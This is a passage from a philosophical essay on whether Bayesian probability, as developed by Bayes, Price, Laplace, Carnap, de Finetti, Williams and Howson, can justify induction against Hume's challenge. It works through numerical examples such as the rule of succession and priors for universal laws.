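This is the formula for r further successes, with r equal to the N − n counters still in the bag. The probability that all the counters are white is above zero, but it depends on the share that has been drawn. After 1,000 white counters from a bag of a million, the next is white with probability 0.999, while the probability that all are white is only 0.001. The probability that all are white reaches one half only when about half the counters have been drawn. The crows examined so far are a tiny fraction of all past, present and future crows, so Broad concluded that this kind of reasoning leaves the probability of a natural law "vanishingly small".

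Zabell points out that the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier published the finite rule in 1799, before Broad. In 1865 the historian Isaac Todhunter remarked how striking it was that the bag and Laplace's unknown chance gave the same answer. Zabell explains that both arrangements are exchangeable and make every number of successes equally probable, so they agree on the probability of any sequence of up to N trials. The low probability of laws therefore follows from Bayes's judgement that every number of successes is equally probable, whether or not events have hidden chances.

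Broad (1944) explains how the next case can be so probable when the law is so improbable. A long run of white counters drawn from a bag makes it likely that all, or very nearly all, of the counters in the bag are white. In either case the next counter will probably be white, so we can predict its colour without deciding whether they all are.

Broad thought that real laws were even less probable than the bag example suggests, because we cannot sample crows fairly. Nobody can observe future crows, or all the crows in distant places, so nature resembles a bag with a rigid partition that we cannot reach past. Suppose the bag holds 100 counters, we can reach only 50, and all 50 are white. If those 50 were a fair sample, the probability that the whole bag is white would be about one half. If the counters on one side give no information about those on the other, the probability is 1/51, or about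 0.02.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap got the same result for laws in a different way when he tried to make inductive probability a part of logic. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he lists every complete description of a small world in a simple language. If there are three individuals and one property that each has or lacks, there are eight descriptions. Giving each description the same weight would rule out learning from experience, just as it does with sequences of trials. Carnap therefore gives a weight of 1/4 to each of the four possible numbers of individuals with the property, and divides that weight equally among the descriptions with that number. The description on which all three have the property gets 1/4, and each of the three on which exactly two have it gets 1/12.

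Treating every possible number of individuals with the property, from 0 to N, as equally probable repeats Bayes's judgement about the number of successes, and the rule of succession follows as a theorem. Before any observation, the hypothesis that all N individuals have the property therefore has probability 1/(N + 1), which approaches zero as N grows.

In 1952 Carnap described a range of inductive methods that differ in a number λ, which determines how slowly we learn. For a single property, n successes in n trials give the next success a probability of (n + λ/2)/(n + λ). When λ is 2, this is Laplace's rule, and ten successes give 11/12. When λ is 20, they give only 2/3. When λ is 0, it is the straight rule, which makes the next success certain after just one. For any finite λ above 0, the probability that the next trial fails shrinks only about as fast as 1/n. The sum of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and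 so on grows without limit, so for every such λ the probability of an endless run of successes is zero.

One response is to give up the claim that laws themselves are probable. Keynes took the claim that all As are Bs, when induction supports it, to mean that any given A is probably B. This is enough for most practical purposes, since an engineer needs only the next bridge to stand. It is less satisfactory for science, where people ask whether a law is true and seem to have better evidence for some laws than for others. If all laws have probability zero, their probabilities cannot reflect that difference.

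### A prior for the law

Scientists rarely just count cases. They deduce consequences from a hypothesis and test them. Broad had already used Bayes's theorem to show that a successful test raises a hypothesis's probability most when the predicted result would otherwise have been improbable. But the final probability always depends on the prior probability too, so if the prior is indefinitely small, successful tests may not make the hypothesis appreciably probable. In the bag example, only two of the N + 1 equally probable hypotheses resemble laws, namely that all the counters are white and that none is.

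Zabell reports that many people saw Broad's result as a serious setback for Laplace's approach, and that it was an important influence on the early work of the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who published together in 1919. To fix the problem, they gave the law itself a nonzero prior probability.

Suppose we give a prior of 0.01 to the law that an event always happens, and spread the other 0.99 uniformly over the possible chances. If the law is true, n successes in n trials are certain. If it is false, their probability is 1/(n + 1), as before. The likelihood ratio in favour of the law is therefore n + 1, and the odds form of Bayes's theorem gives

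posterior odds on the law = (0.01 ÷ 0.99) × (n + 1).

After ten successes the odds on the law are 1 to 9, so its probability is 0.1. The probability reaches one half after 98 successes. After 1,000 the odds are 1,001 to 99, a probability of 0.91, and after 10,000 the probability is 0.99. A single failure reduces it to zero, and the other probabilities are then what they would have been if nobody had considered the law.

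A smaller prior only delays this. With a prior of one in a million, the law reaches a probability of one half after about a million successes. Rathmanner and Hutter work out the case of a prior of one half, where 100 black ravens raise the probability that all ravens are black to about 0.99. Earman states more generally that, in Bayes's problem, the probability of the law approaches 1 as successes accumulate if the prior gives any positive probability to a chance of exactly 1.

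The remedy also shows a gap in Price's argument that small risks add up until continued repetition becomes improbable. A probability can keep decreasing without ever falling below a fixed level. If the law has a prior probability of 0.01 and the first 1,000 trials succeed, the probability that the next million will all succeed is about 0.91, because it can't be lower than the law's probability after those 1,000 successes. On the uniform prior it would be about 0.001.

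### What entitles anyone to the prior?

Anyone who adopts the prior of 0.01 has to give up Bayes's idea of ignorance, on which every number of successes is equally probable. In ten trials, the new prior gives ten successes a probability of 0.10 and each smaller number 0.09. In a million trials, it makes complete success about 10,000 times as probable as any other number. A defender of Bayes could fairly ask how someone who knows nothing about an event can favour one result so heavily.

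The uniform prior is not neutral either, because it implies complete confidence that an endless series will contain an exception. Someone who knows nothing about an event is no more justified in that confidence than in believing the law. Even Laplace, who used the uniform prior freely, called weighing cases that are not equally possible "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance".

It is also hard to say which hypotheses deserve a positive prior. Rathmanner and Hutter ask why "all ravens are black" should have one when "no ravens are black" and "exactly half are black" do not. A chance of 1/π might be just as reasonable in some problems. We can't give every exact value a positive prior, because there are too many values between 0 and 1 for the priors to sum to 1. We therefore have to choose, and Jeffreys proposed favouring simpler laws.

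The choice matters more than the figure of 0.91 suggests. Suppose we also give 0.01 to the hypothesis that the event fails, on average, once in ten billion trials, and spread the remaining 0.98 uniformly. A thousand successes are almost as probable on this hypothesis as on the law, so they leave the law with a probability of about 0.48. It would take about seven billion successes to make the law even twice as probable as this rival. The evidence in the original example made the law probable only because nearly all the competing probability lay on chances of success well below 1, which a thousand successes count heavily against.

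Earman thinks rationality requires only that degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability and that people revise them by conditional probability when they learn something new. On this view, Bayes's attempt to find the one correct prior was bound to fail. Anyone can rationally give a universal law a positive prior, and doing so is useful in some contexts, but nobody is obliged to.

On this view, two people can reason faultlessly from the same 1,000 successes and give the law probabilities of 0 and 0.91. They will nearly agree about the next trial, with the first giving success a probability of 0.9990 and the second 0.9999. But further successes will never make them agree about the law, because a prior of zero cannot rise. If they had started from 0.01 and 0.5 instead, both would be above 0.999 after 100,000 successes. Earman's position thus allows observed regularity to make an exceptionless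 law probable, but only for people who gave the law a prior probability above zero.

The defence most people would give for a positive prior is itself an inference from observed cases to an unobserved one: science has found many laws that seem to have no exceptions, so a new one is worth taking seriously. Price similarly appealed to experience when he said that people who know nature to be regular may expect more than his newcomer can. Broad (1920), in *The Relation Between Induction and Probability*, agreed that the calculus needs help of this kind. He wrote that induction seemed to be a "guessing game in which we have so far had surprising luck" without some further proposition about nature.

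## Does the calculation assume what Hume asked to have justified?

Bayes and Price had already relied on propositions of the kind that Broad thought induction needs. The axioms of probability do not determine how probable another sunrise is after a thousand sunrises. To get a number, Bayes and Price also need these assumptions:

1. The event has a single chance, which is the same in every trial, past and future.
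2. Given that chance, the trials are independent, so the result of one makes no difference to the probability of another.
3. There is a settled way to tell which occurrences are trials of the same kind, and which results count as the same.
4. Before the trials, equal intervals of the chance are equally probable.

Following Hume, we can test each assumption by asking whether reasoning alone can establish it or whether our only support for it comes from experience. If the support comes from experience, the assumption itself rests on induction and cannot be the foundation of all induction.

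The first two are easy to overlook. Howson explains that Laplace pictured an infinite urn with a fixed proportion of black tickets, which allowed him to treat the observations as independent and the chance as constant. Zabell quotes Jevons as writing that "nature is to us like an infinite ballot-box" from which we draw ball after ball. If we accept this picture, only the proportion is unknown, so the calculation seems to need nothing except our ignorance of it.

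### The fixed chance

On Bayes's table, the line stays in place while someone throws the ball O. Suppose instead that tonight someone may throw the ball W again and draw a new line. An observer has seen n successes and no failures, and gives a probability of c to the old line's staying where it is. If it stays, the rule of succession applies. If there is a new line, the probability of success tomorrow is 1/2, as it was before any trials. Therefore

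P(success tomorrow) = c × (n + 1)/(n + 2) + (1 − c) × 1/2.

When c is 1, this is Laplace's rule. When c is 0, the probability of success tomorrow is 1/2 whatever has happened so far, even a million successes. When c is 0.8, no record, however long, can raise the probability above 0.9.

A change tonight is just as likely after a long run of successes as before it. The probability of n successes up to today is 1/(n + 1) whether or not someone draws a new line tonight, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1 and Bayes's theorem leaves c unchanged. The same is true of any two hypotheses that give the same probability to everything observed so far and differ only about the future. Past evidence cannot favour either of them, which is Hume's circle stated in terms of probability.

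One could reply that the line might have moved on earlier nights too, and that a steady record is evidence that it seldom moves. This is correct, but it tells us about tonight only if the risk of a change is the same tonight as it was on earlier nights. The reply therefore makes the first assumption again, this time about changes in the chance.

The observer need not be certain that the chance will stay the same. Even if c is only 0.1, a long run of successes raises the probability of another towards 0.55. But instead of being thrown afresh, the line could move to the mirror-image position, so that a chance of x becomes 1 − x and a long run of successes is a reason to expect failure. If the observer thinks this move as likely as the line staying put, the two possibilities cancel out and the probability of success tomorrow is 1/2. To expect success, the observer must therefore begin by thinking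 continuity more probable than reversal, and the past record cannot justify that preference because it fits both equally well.

So assuming a fixed chance is a form of the uniformity principle. It is weaker than assuming that future results will look like past ones, since a fair coin's next ten tosses need not resemble its last ten, even though its chance of heads is fixed. But it still requires unobserved trials to have the same chance as observed ones. Hume had already made this point about the merchant ships, where even a partial expectation depends on transferring a past proportion to the future. And no one can demonstrate that a chance will stay fixed, because we can suppose without contradiction that a coin bends or a machine wears out.

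Bayes could answer that he was writing about events that happen under the same circumstances, so repeated trials have the same chance by definition. This protects his theorem, but before applying it to tomorrow's sunrise, we have to know that the sunrise will happen under the same circumstances as past ones, which we cannot establish by definition. Price would appeal to his principle that events that constantly recur must have a standing cause, but a cause that has operated until now may stop.

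Eighteenth-century writers already disagreed about this step from urns to nature. The French mathematician Condorcet wrote in 1785 that someone drawing from ten million white balls and one black one has the same kind of reason to expect white as we have to expect the sun tomorrow. Prevost and L'Huilier replied in 1799 that the two beliefs differ in kind, since a child or an animal expects natural events to recur without calculating. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand later objected that the probability of drawing the black ball is a fact about the urn, so anyone who gives a different figure is mistaken, whereas the probability of the sunrise varies from one mind to another. Zabell, who collects these exchanges, finds surprisingly little argument in most of them. But Bertrand's contrast is useful, because Condorcet stipulates what is in his urn, while we know what nature contains only from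 what has been observed so far.

### Independence

In *MS 472 (1903)*, the manuscript of a lecture, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce points out that a stable ratio is not enough for the laws of chance to hold. We must also be sufficiently sure that no law governs the order of the cases. If every second case has the property, he says, the laws of chance will not hold.

Suppose a lamp has lit on every second press of a button for twenty presses. Bayes's rule uses only the totals, ten successes and ten failures, and gives the next press a probability of 11/22, or 1/2. Anyone who noticed the pattern would predict the next result with some confidence. Someone who assumes the presses are independent has ruled out such patterns before the first press, so no number of presses can reveal one.

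Successes can even make another success less likely. Someone who deals ten red cards from a shuffled pack of 52 should give the next card a 16/42 probability of being red, about 0.38, while the rule of succession gives 11/12. According to Zabell, Venn used examples of this sort against the rule. A defender can fairly reply that the dealer knows what is in the pack and so is not ignorant in the way Bayes requires. But somebody who knew nothing about a process would not know whether it worked like a coin, a pack of cards or the alternating lamp. People learn this from experience of similar processes, so the assumption of independence does no better on Hume's test than the assumption of a fixed chance.

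### Which events count as the same?

Venn's complaint about the shark and the pilot fish was that one sighting does not settle which features have to be repeated. The same complaint applies to longer records. De Morgan had said that if someone on a river bank sees ten ships pass, all with flags, the odds are 11 to 1 that the next ship will carry one. Venn asked why De Morgan had specified only a flag, and not its size or shape.

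The choice of description can reverse the prediction. Suppose that all ten ships passed in the morning with flags and the next is due in the afternoon. Call a ship "regular" if it passes in the morning with a flag or in the afternoon without one. All ten ships were regular, so the rule of succession gives a probability of 11/12 that the next will be too, and so will have no flag. The same rule applied to flags gives a probability of 11/12 that it will have one. These cannot both be right, since the probabilities of a flag and of no flag cannot add up to more than 1. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made such examples famous in the twentieth century as the "new riddle of induction". Nobody would seriously use "regular" to make predictions, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer flags, since both descriptions fit the ten ships perfectly.

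Venn showed that plentiful statistics do not remove the difficulty. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten people with consumption. John Smith is English and has consumption. The two statistics are consistent, but they support opposite expectations about him. Venn thought that in practice we would rely on the statistic about consumption, because the state of Smith's lungs probably matters more to his health than where he was born. Venn noted that this judgement draws on empirical knowledge from outside the statistics.

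Hume's question about the next loaf of bread raises the same problem. The claim that unobserved cases resemble observed ones is indefinite until someone specifies in what respects, because any two things resemble each other in some respects and differ in others. Bayes avoided this problem by stipulating what counts as the event M. The stipulation is harmless on his table, but in nature somebody has to choose the event, and a sensible choice depends on what we have already learned from experience about which features go together.

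### Equal sequences or equal frequencies?

The uniform prior is only one way to express ignorance as equal probabilities, although it looks like the most modest of the four assumptions. Suppose someone is about to press the button on an unfamiliar machine four times, and each press will either succeed or fail. There are sixteen possible sequences of results and five possible numbers of successes, from 0 to 4. A person who knows nothing about the machine could treat the sixteen sequences as equally probable. Alternatively, they could follow Bayes and give each of the five numbers a probability of one fifth, split equally among the sequences with that number of successes.

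| Successes in four presses | Number of sequences | Probability of each, if sequences are equal | Probability of each, if frequencies are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

The lamp lights on the first three presses. Only two of the sixteen sequences are still possible, one with a fourth success and one with a failure at the end. If all sequences were equally probable, these two still are, and the probability that the lamp lights on the fourth press is 1/2. If all frequencies were equally probable, the sequence of four successes started with a probability of 1/5 and the other with 1/20. The probability of a fourth success is then

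(1/5) ÷ (1/5 + 1/20) = 4/5.

The first method still gives 1/2 however long the run of successes, while the second gives 1,001/1,002 after a thousand. Both start from the same ignorance and obey the axioms of probability, but only the second allows anyone to learn from experience.

The English mathematician George Boole made this objection in 1854. He compared the sunrise to drawing a white ball from a bag of infinitely many balls, each black or white, and treated every possible assignment of colours as equally probable. The probability that the next ball is white is then 1/2, however many white balls have come before it. Boole accepted that some other assumptions lead to Laplace's rule, but considered them exceptional. He concluded more generally that when we fill a gap in our data with a hypothesis, the answer depends on the hypothesis, and probability theory gives no basis for choosing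 one.

Boole found a similar gap in an argument of De Morgan's about the planets. De Morgan calculated that if their orbits were tilted at random, the probability that the tilts would add up to as little as they do was 0.00000012. He inferred odds of more than eight million to 1 that some cause was responsible. Boole pointed out that these odds follow only if randomness and a cause are equally probable beforehand, and if a cause was certain to produce so small a total. If a cause had only one chance in a million of producing it, then with equal priors the odds in favour of a cause are only about 8 to 1. De Morgan's figure depended on both the prior probability of a cause and the probability that a cause would produce so small a total, but he had stated neither and had no way to find them.

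About a century later, Carnap compared the two weightings and chose to weight frequencies equally because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, weighting sequences equally makes it impossible to learn from experience. This is a good reason for anyone who already thinks people should learn from experience, but it doesn't answer Hume, who asked what justifies doing so.

Carnap later treated the choice among inductive methods as a practical one, writing that a scientist may change methods "just as he changes a saw or an automobile". But people usually choose a saw because saws of that type have cut well before, and someone who chose an inductive method because it had worked before would be relying on induction. Howson and Peter Urbach, whom the same encyclopedia quotes, similarly argued that if we decide empirically whether a method is adequate, the standard by which we decide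 needs its own justification.

### Describing the unknown

Equal division also gives different probabilities depending on which quantity we divide. In Howson's version of a well-known puzzle, someone has mixed wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3. If equal intervals of this ratio are equally probable, the probability that there is more than twice as much wine as water is the length from 2 to 3 divided by the length from 1/3 to 3, which is 3/8. But we know just as little about the ratio of water to wine, which is also between 1/3 and 3. If equal intervals of that ratio are equally probable instead, the answer is 1/16, because the ratio must be below 1/2 and the length from 1/3 to 1/2 is 1/16 of the whole range. Howson considers such problems a serious and ultimately fatal threat to Bayes and Laplace's theory, because the theory is based on uniform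 distributions.

The same puzzle arises for an unknown chance. Someone who does not know the chance x that a press lights the lamp also does not know x², the chance that two presses in a row both light it. The probability that x is below one half is 1/2 if equal intervals of x are equally probable, but 1/4 if equal intervals of x² are equally probable. In this case the disagreement soon becomes unimportant. After three successes, the probability of a fourth is 4/5 on the first prior and 5/6 on the second, and after a thousand successes the two differ by about one part in a million.

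The Scholium also gives Bayes a reply. It starts from observable numbers of successes and treats them as equally probable. A prior that is uniform in x² conflicts with this judgement even for a single press, since it gives success a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Someone who accepts Bayes's judgement for every number of trials therefore has a reason to prefer x to x² and to all other ways of describing the chance. The wine and water puzzle has no such solution, because nothing in it corresponds to counting successes.

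However, people can observe sequences as easily as they can count successes, so this reply does not meet Boole's objection. Keynes's treatment of the paradoxes raises a further problem for Bayes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Keynes considered a book whose cover is of unknown colour. If "red" and "not red" are equally probable, then so are "green" and "not green", and "blue" and "not blue", and the probabilities of the three colours add up to more than 1. He proposed applying the principle of indifference only to alternatives that we cannot divide further. This rules out "not red", which divides into green, blue and so on. But it also rules out "three successes in four presses", which divides into four sequences, whereas a complete sequence of results does not divide. The restriction that removes the paradox of the book therefore favours treating all sequences as equally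 probable, in which case earlier results do not change the probability of the next one.

Jeffreys tried another solution, a rule for choosing priors that gives equivalent results however one describes the unknown quantity. For the chance of success in a fixed number of trials, his rule gives a probability of 7/8 for a fourth success after three. Howson grants that rules of this kind escape the paradoxes of description, but finds it rather ad hoc to choose any particular one.

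Bayes has a better answer to Boole. Treating all sequences as equally probable does not express ignorance of the chance, because it gives exactly the probabilities of a fair coin. In a hundred presses, the probability of between 40 and 60 successes is about 0.96 if all sequences are equally probable, and about 0.21 if all frequencies are. Someone who treats all sequences as equally probable is therefore as confident as someone who knows that the chance is one half, whereas in Bayes's problem we know nothing about the chance. This is a strong argument if we already grant that the event has a fixed but unknown chance. Without that premise, there is no chance to be ignorant of, and treating all sequences as equally probable is as natural an expression of ignorance as treating all frequencies that way. The defence of the fourth assumption therefore depends on the first.

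### Total ignorance

Price also protected the calculation by restricting it to people with no previous knowledge of nature. This excludes many counterexamples, including the pack of cards. Venn answered that he could hardly conceive of anyone in that position, since we can always connect a new phenomenon with some generalisation we already accept.

Zabell considers the problem fatal to all such defences, because anyone who understands the words that describe an event already knows something about it. Jevons had assigned a probability of 1/2 to the proposition that "a platythliptic coefficient is positive" because, he said, we know nothing about it. Keynes replied that we do know something about coefficients and about being positive. He asked whether Jevons would also assign a probability of 1/2 to every statement in Arabic for people who know no Arabic.

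Price's newcomer faces a similar difficulty. To count returns of the sun, he must recognise this morning's bright disc as the one that set last night and regard each day as another trial of the same kind, so he cannot be totally ignorant. Price used him to separate what repetition contributes from what other knowledge contributes, and the imaginary case still serves that purpose if we simply give him the ability to count. But that ability includes the third assumption, so the story cannot show that the calculation begins from ignorance alone.

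### How much of Hume's challenge does this meet?

Given the four assumptions, the results are theorems. Anyone who accepts the assumptions and, after three successes, still gives a fourth a probability of 1/2 has made a mistake in reasoning. The calculation meets part of Hume's challenge, since it is reasoning that supports a stronger conclusion from a hundred instances than from one. Price could also say how strong an expectation should be. Hume's appeal to custom does not settle this, since a habit can be too strong or too weak for the evidence.

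Hume's challenge still applies to the calculation's assumptions. No one can demonstrate that a chance will stay fixed, that trials are independent or that flags are the right thing to count, and supporting these claims from experience requires induction. The uniform prior describes a person's initial expectations and makes no claim about nature, so experience cannot refute it. But the probability axioms do not require it, and they also allow a person to assign every sequence of outcomes the same probability.

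Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, accepts Hume's argument and reads it as showing that a sound inductive inference needs, besides the data, at least one independent assumption that weights some possibilities consistent with the data more heavily than others. On this view, probability theory is a genuine logic of induction. Like deductive logic, it shows what follows from given premises but does not justify them. Millican (1996), in *Hume, Induction, and Probability*, thinks that only a probabilistic argument made independently of experience has much prospect of defeating Hume. After examining several modern attempts, he concludes that, on the whole, Hume "appears to be vindicated".

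Howson's account fits Bayes's theorem well, but it does not give Price the exact degree of confidence he wanted for every conclusion from experience. Price could calculate how strongly his newcomer should expect another sunrise if the sun has a fixed chance of returning, but the newcomer cannot establish from the theorem, or from any number of past sunrises, that the chance is fixed.

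## Do later probabilistic arguments escape the circle?

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) showed how someone can learn from experience without believing in a fixed, unknown chance. He started from exchangeability, the judgement that the order of the results does not matter.

### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose someone imagines pressing the button on the unfamiliar machine over and over without end, and judges that any two sequences of the same length with the same number of successes are equally probable. According to de Finetti's representation theorem, there is then a probability distribution for a number x between 0 and 1 such that

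P(a particular sequence with s successes and f failures) = the average of x^s(1 − x)^f,

where the average gives each value of x its weight in that distribution. Bayes would do the same calculation if x were an unknown chance and the distribution were its prior. So anyone who judges the presses exchangeable has the same expectations as someone who believes in a fixed chance, independent trials and a prior, but need not believe that the machine has such a chance.

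It is easy to see how learning follows. The probability of a success on the first press is the average of x, and the probability of two successes in a row is the average of x². Therefore

P(second success | first success) = (average of x²) ÷ (average of x).

Whenever x has more than one possible value, the average of its square is larger than the square of its average. This ratio is therefore larger than the average of x, which means that the first success has made a second more probable. With a uniform distribution, the average of x² is 1/3 and the average of x is 1/2, so the probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as on Bayes's table.

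This is an advance on Bayes and Price. People can observe sequences and ask whether the order matters, whereas nobody can observe a chance, or the independence of two trials given that chance. De Finetti regarded probabilities as degrees of belief, so he did not think the judgement of exchangeability had to describe a hidden fact about the machine.

Exchangeability does not guarantee learning, however. Treating all sequences as equally probable, as in Boole's objection, also makes order irrelevant, but it puts all the weight on x = 1/2 and so rules out learning. The theorem also requires a series that could continue for ever. The colours of cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, but the pack is finite, and each red card dealt makes the next less likely to be red because fewer red cards remain.

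The more serious difficulty is that the series has to include future trials. Someone who judges today's press and tomorrow's exchangeable thinks a success today and a failure tomorrow is as probable as a failure today and a success tomorrow. Over many trials this is a strong commitment. Anyone who judges an endless series exchangeable must be at least 98 per cent sure, before the first trial, that the frequencies of success in the first 10,000 trials and in the next 10,000 will differ by no more than 0.05. This follows from de Finetti's law of large numbers, whatever distribution the person has for x.

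The axioms do not require such confidence. Someone could judge all presses before midnight exchangeable with one another, and all presses after midnight likewise, but think the earlier presses irrelevant to the later ones. This person would learn from experience until midnight and then have to start again. To rule this out, we must judge that midnight makes no difference, which is a judgement of uniformity. Henderson describes exchangeability as a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the future resembles the past.

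People seldom hold strictly to the judgement that order is irrelevant. The statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately for several dozen digits, ending with a 1. Any sensible person would expect a 0 next, he said, and so had never entirely accepted that judgement. If a machine fails forty times and then succeeds ten times in a row, most of us would suspect that something had changed. Yet on Bayes's prior the probability of another success is 11/52, or about 0.21, the same as if the ten successes had been scattered among the failures.

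Weaker judgements of symmetry can deal with some of these cases. For example, someone might treat two sequences as equally probable only if they begin with the same result and contain the same numbers of changes from success to failure and from failure to success. This person can learn that a lamp alternates, but they must still assume that the changes will continue as they have so far. Their assumption about the future is now about the changes between results rather than the results themselves.

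### Do most samples resemble the population?

The American philosopher Donald Williams (1947) and the Australian philosopher David Stove (1986) tried to justify induction by counting samples, without a prior. Stove had explained why he thought an argument of this kind was possible in a 1973 book chapter, *Our Historical Debts to Hume's Argument for Scepticism*. He took Hume's scepticism to rest on the premises that inductive arguments are never deductively valid and that all invalid arguments are unreasonable. He accepted the first premise but rejected the second, holding that one invalid argument can support its conclusion better than another.

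Williams's example of a reasonable but invalid argument is the proportional syllogism. In Henderson's illustration, if 90 per cent of the rabbits in a population are white and we observe one of them, we infer with probability 0.9 that it is white. Williams applied this form of argument to samples instead of rabbits. Suppose there are a million ravens, past, present and future, and consider every possible sample of 10,000. If half of all ravens are black, about 95 per cent of the samples contain between 49 and 51 per cent black ravens. If nine-tenths are black, 99.9 per cent of the samples come within one percentage point of the true figure. Whatever the composition of the population, at least 95 per cent of the samples come that close. The argument then runs as follows:

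1. At least 95 per cent of samples of 10,000 match the population to within one percentage point.
2. We have a sample of 10,000.
3. So it is at least 95 per cent probable that our sample matches the population.
4. All the ravens in our sample are black.
5. So it is at least 95 per cent probable that at least 99 per cent of all ravens are black.

The first premise is pure arithmetic. It assumes no prior, no hidden chance and nothing about the course of nature, so this argument is the most direct attempt to give Hume the reasoning he asked for.

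One weakness is the step from 3 to 5, which uses the observed frequency, and the mint example showed how it can fail. Before the tosses, the frequency of heads was almost certain to fall close to the coin's chance of heads. After an unusual run of heads, it was probably not close, because nearly all the mint's coins were fair. Williams could reply that we know what the mint makes, and that his argument is for people with no such information. But the figure of 95 per cent still holds after we observe a particular frequency only if no composition far from that frequency was much more probable beforehand than those near it. This is a condition on the prior, even if nobody specifies a prior.

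Because of its other weakness, the argument fails to answer Hume. The American philosopher Everett Nelson objected in 1948 that the arithmetic concerns all possible samples, whereas we need to know about the ones we are likely to select. Suppose that half of the million ravens have already lived and half are still to come, that all the past ones were black, and that all the future ones will be white. About 95 per cent of all possible samples still contain between 49 and 51 per cent black ravens. But every sample anyone can collect today is entirely black and therefore misleading. Samples drawn wholly from the past make up fewer than one in 10^3,000 of the total, so the proportion in the first premise holds even if all of them are unrepresentative.

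The argument helps to explain why pollsters can trust a random sample of voters. It would be much stronger in the case of ravens if we could draw them at random from past and future alike, but we can't draw ravens that haven't hatched yet. Williams replied that we have no reason to revise the probability without evidence that our sample is unrepresentative. But we do know that the sample comes from only one part of the population, like the counters on the near side of Broad's partition. To treat it as a fair sample of the whole, we have to assume that the difference between past and future doesn't matter, which is what Hume asked us to justify.

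### Will everyone agree in the end?

A third approach is to accept that people start with different priors and argue that evidence will bring them together. Suppose Ann has a uniform prior for the machine's chance of success, while Ben strongly suspects that the chance is about one half. His prior is proportional to x^49(1 − x)^49, as though he had started with Ann's prior and already seen 49 successes and 49 failures. The machine then succeeds on seven presses out of every ten.

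| Presses so far | Ann's probability for the next success | Ben's probability for the next success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Howson explains that the likelihood x^s(1 − x)^f, as a function of x, narrows to a spike at the observed frequency as trials accumulate. Values of x away from the spike soon carry negligible weight, so the shape of the prior hardly matters, provided it does not vanish near the observed frequency. This explains well how scientists with different opinions can end up agreeing about a drug or a die.

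Ann and Ben both assume a fixed chance, but more general results do not require this assumption. In 1962 the American mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two people who see the same evidence, revise their beliefs by conditional probability, and agree at the start on which outcomes have probability zero. They proved that each person is certain beforehand that their probabilities for the whole future will come together. If events follow a course to which both people gave probability zero, the theorem does not guarantee that their probabilities will come together.

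The condition about zeros is stricter than it looks. People cannot meet it by giving every possible course of events some probability above zero, because Howson shows that no prior can do this. At most ten endless sequences can each have a probability of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on, because the total cannot exceed 1. All the sequences with a positive probability could therefore be put in a numbered list. But there are as many endless sequences of successes and failures as there are numbers between 0 and 1, too many for any list, so every prior must give zero to nearly all of them. Two people who agree about the zeros therefore share a substantial opinion about how the world might go, so they cannot claim merely to have kept an open mind.

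Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem does not specify how many observations agreement will take. Suppose that Ann and Ben consider only two hypotheses about another machine: that it always succeeds, and that it succeeds a million times and fails ever after. Ann gives the first a probability of 0.99 and Ben gives it 0.01. A million successes are certain on either hypothesis, so observing them leaves both probabilities unchanged. Ann is then 99 per cent sure that the next press will succeed, and Ben is 99 per cent sure that it will fail. After that press they will agree completely, as the theorem requires. Before it, they share a million observations, but neither the observations nor the theorem shows which of them has the more reasonable expectation. The example works with any number in place of a million.

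People can also agree and still be wrong. Two people who both treat the alternating lamp as a machine with a fixed chance will agree ever more closely that the probability of another success is 1/2, and both will miss the obvious pattern. Convergence shows that some differences between priors eventually stop mattering, but it does not justify what anyone believes now or support the assumptions that all parties share.

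### A logic of consistency

Howson gives up trying to justify inductive conclusions. He ends his discussion of induction with "Hume was right", but also says he has solved Hume's problem by separating the justification of inductive reasoning from the justification of the beliefs it leads to. His logic starts from prior probabilities, as deductive logic starts from premises. As Howson writes, "you must put synthetic judgements in to get synthetic judgements out", where a synthetic judgement is one that logic alone cannot show to be true or false.

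Following the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1903–1930), Howson regards the rules of probability as rules of consistency for partial beliefs. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 both to rain tomorrow and to no rain. By Bayes's definition, this person should consider £60 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, and for one that pays £100 if it does not. The two tickets together cost £120 but are certain to pay exactly £100. The person's beliefs conflict with one another, and we can see this without knowing anything about the weather.

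Consistency of this kind concerns beliefs held at one time. To describe learning, Howson needs a further rule, conditionalisation, which requires someone who learns E, and nothing more, to replace the old probability of each hypothesis H with the old P(H | E). The axioms do not require this, so someone whose probability for rain given dark clouds is 0.7 can see dark clouds, adopt a probability of 0.4 for rain, and break no axiom before or after the change.

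*Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (de Canson, 2025) traces the belief that this rule solves the problem of induction back to the 1960s, and reports that it was common among Bayesians long before Howson's book. Ramsey had objected that conclusions reached by conditionalisation are justified only if the initial degrees of belief are, and several recent philosophers have said the same. De Canson points out that this objection does not yet count against Howson, who never promised to justify anyone's conclusions. Howson's position makes better sense if we add Peirce's idea that we can only begin an inquiry from the beliefs we already have, and that what needs justifying is how we change them.

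De Canson argues that the position still fails. The rule of conditionalisation has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, people ought to avoid combining particular priors and evidence with the wrong posteriors. They can comply by deciding that their priors were foolish and dropping them, so the rule does not determine what they should believe next. On the stronger reading, anyone with those priors and that evidence ought to adopt the corresponding posteriors. Howson needs the stronger reading if his logic is to direct how people change their minds. But conditionalisation preserves as much of a person's earlier opinions as the new evidence allows, and there is no reason to preserve opinions that have nothing in their favour. Justifying the rule would therefore require justifying the priors, which Howson had hoped to avoid.

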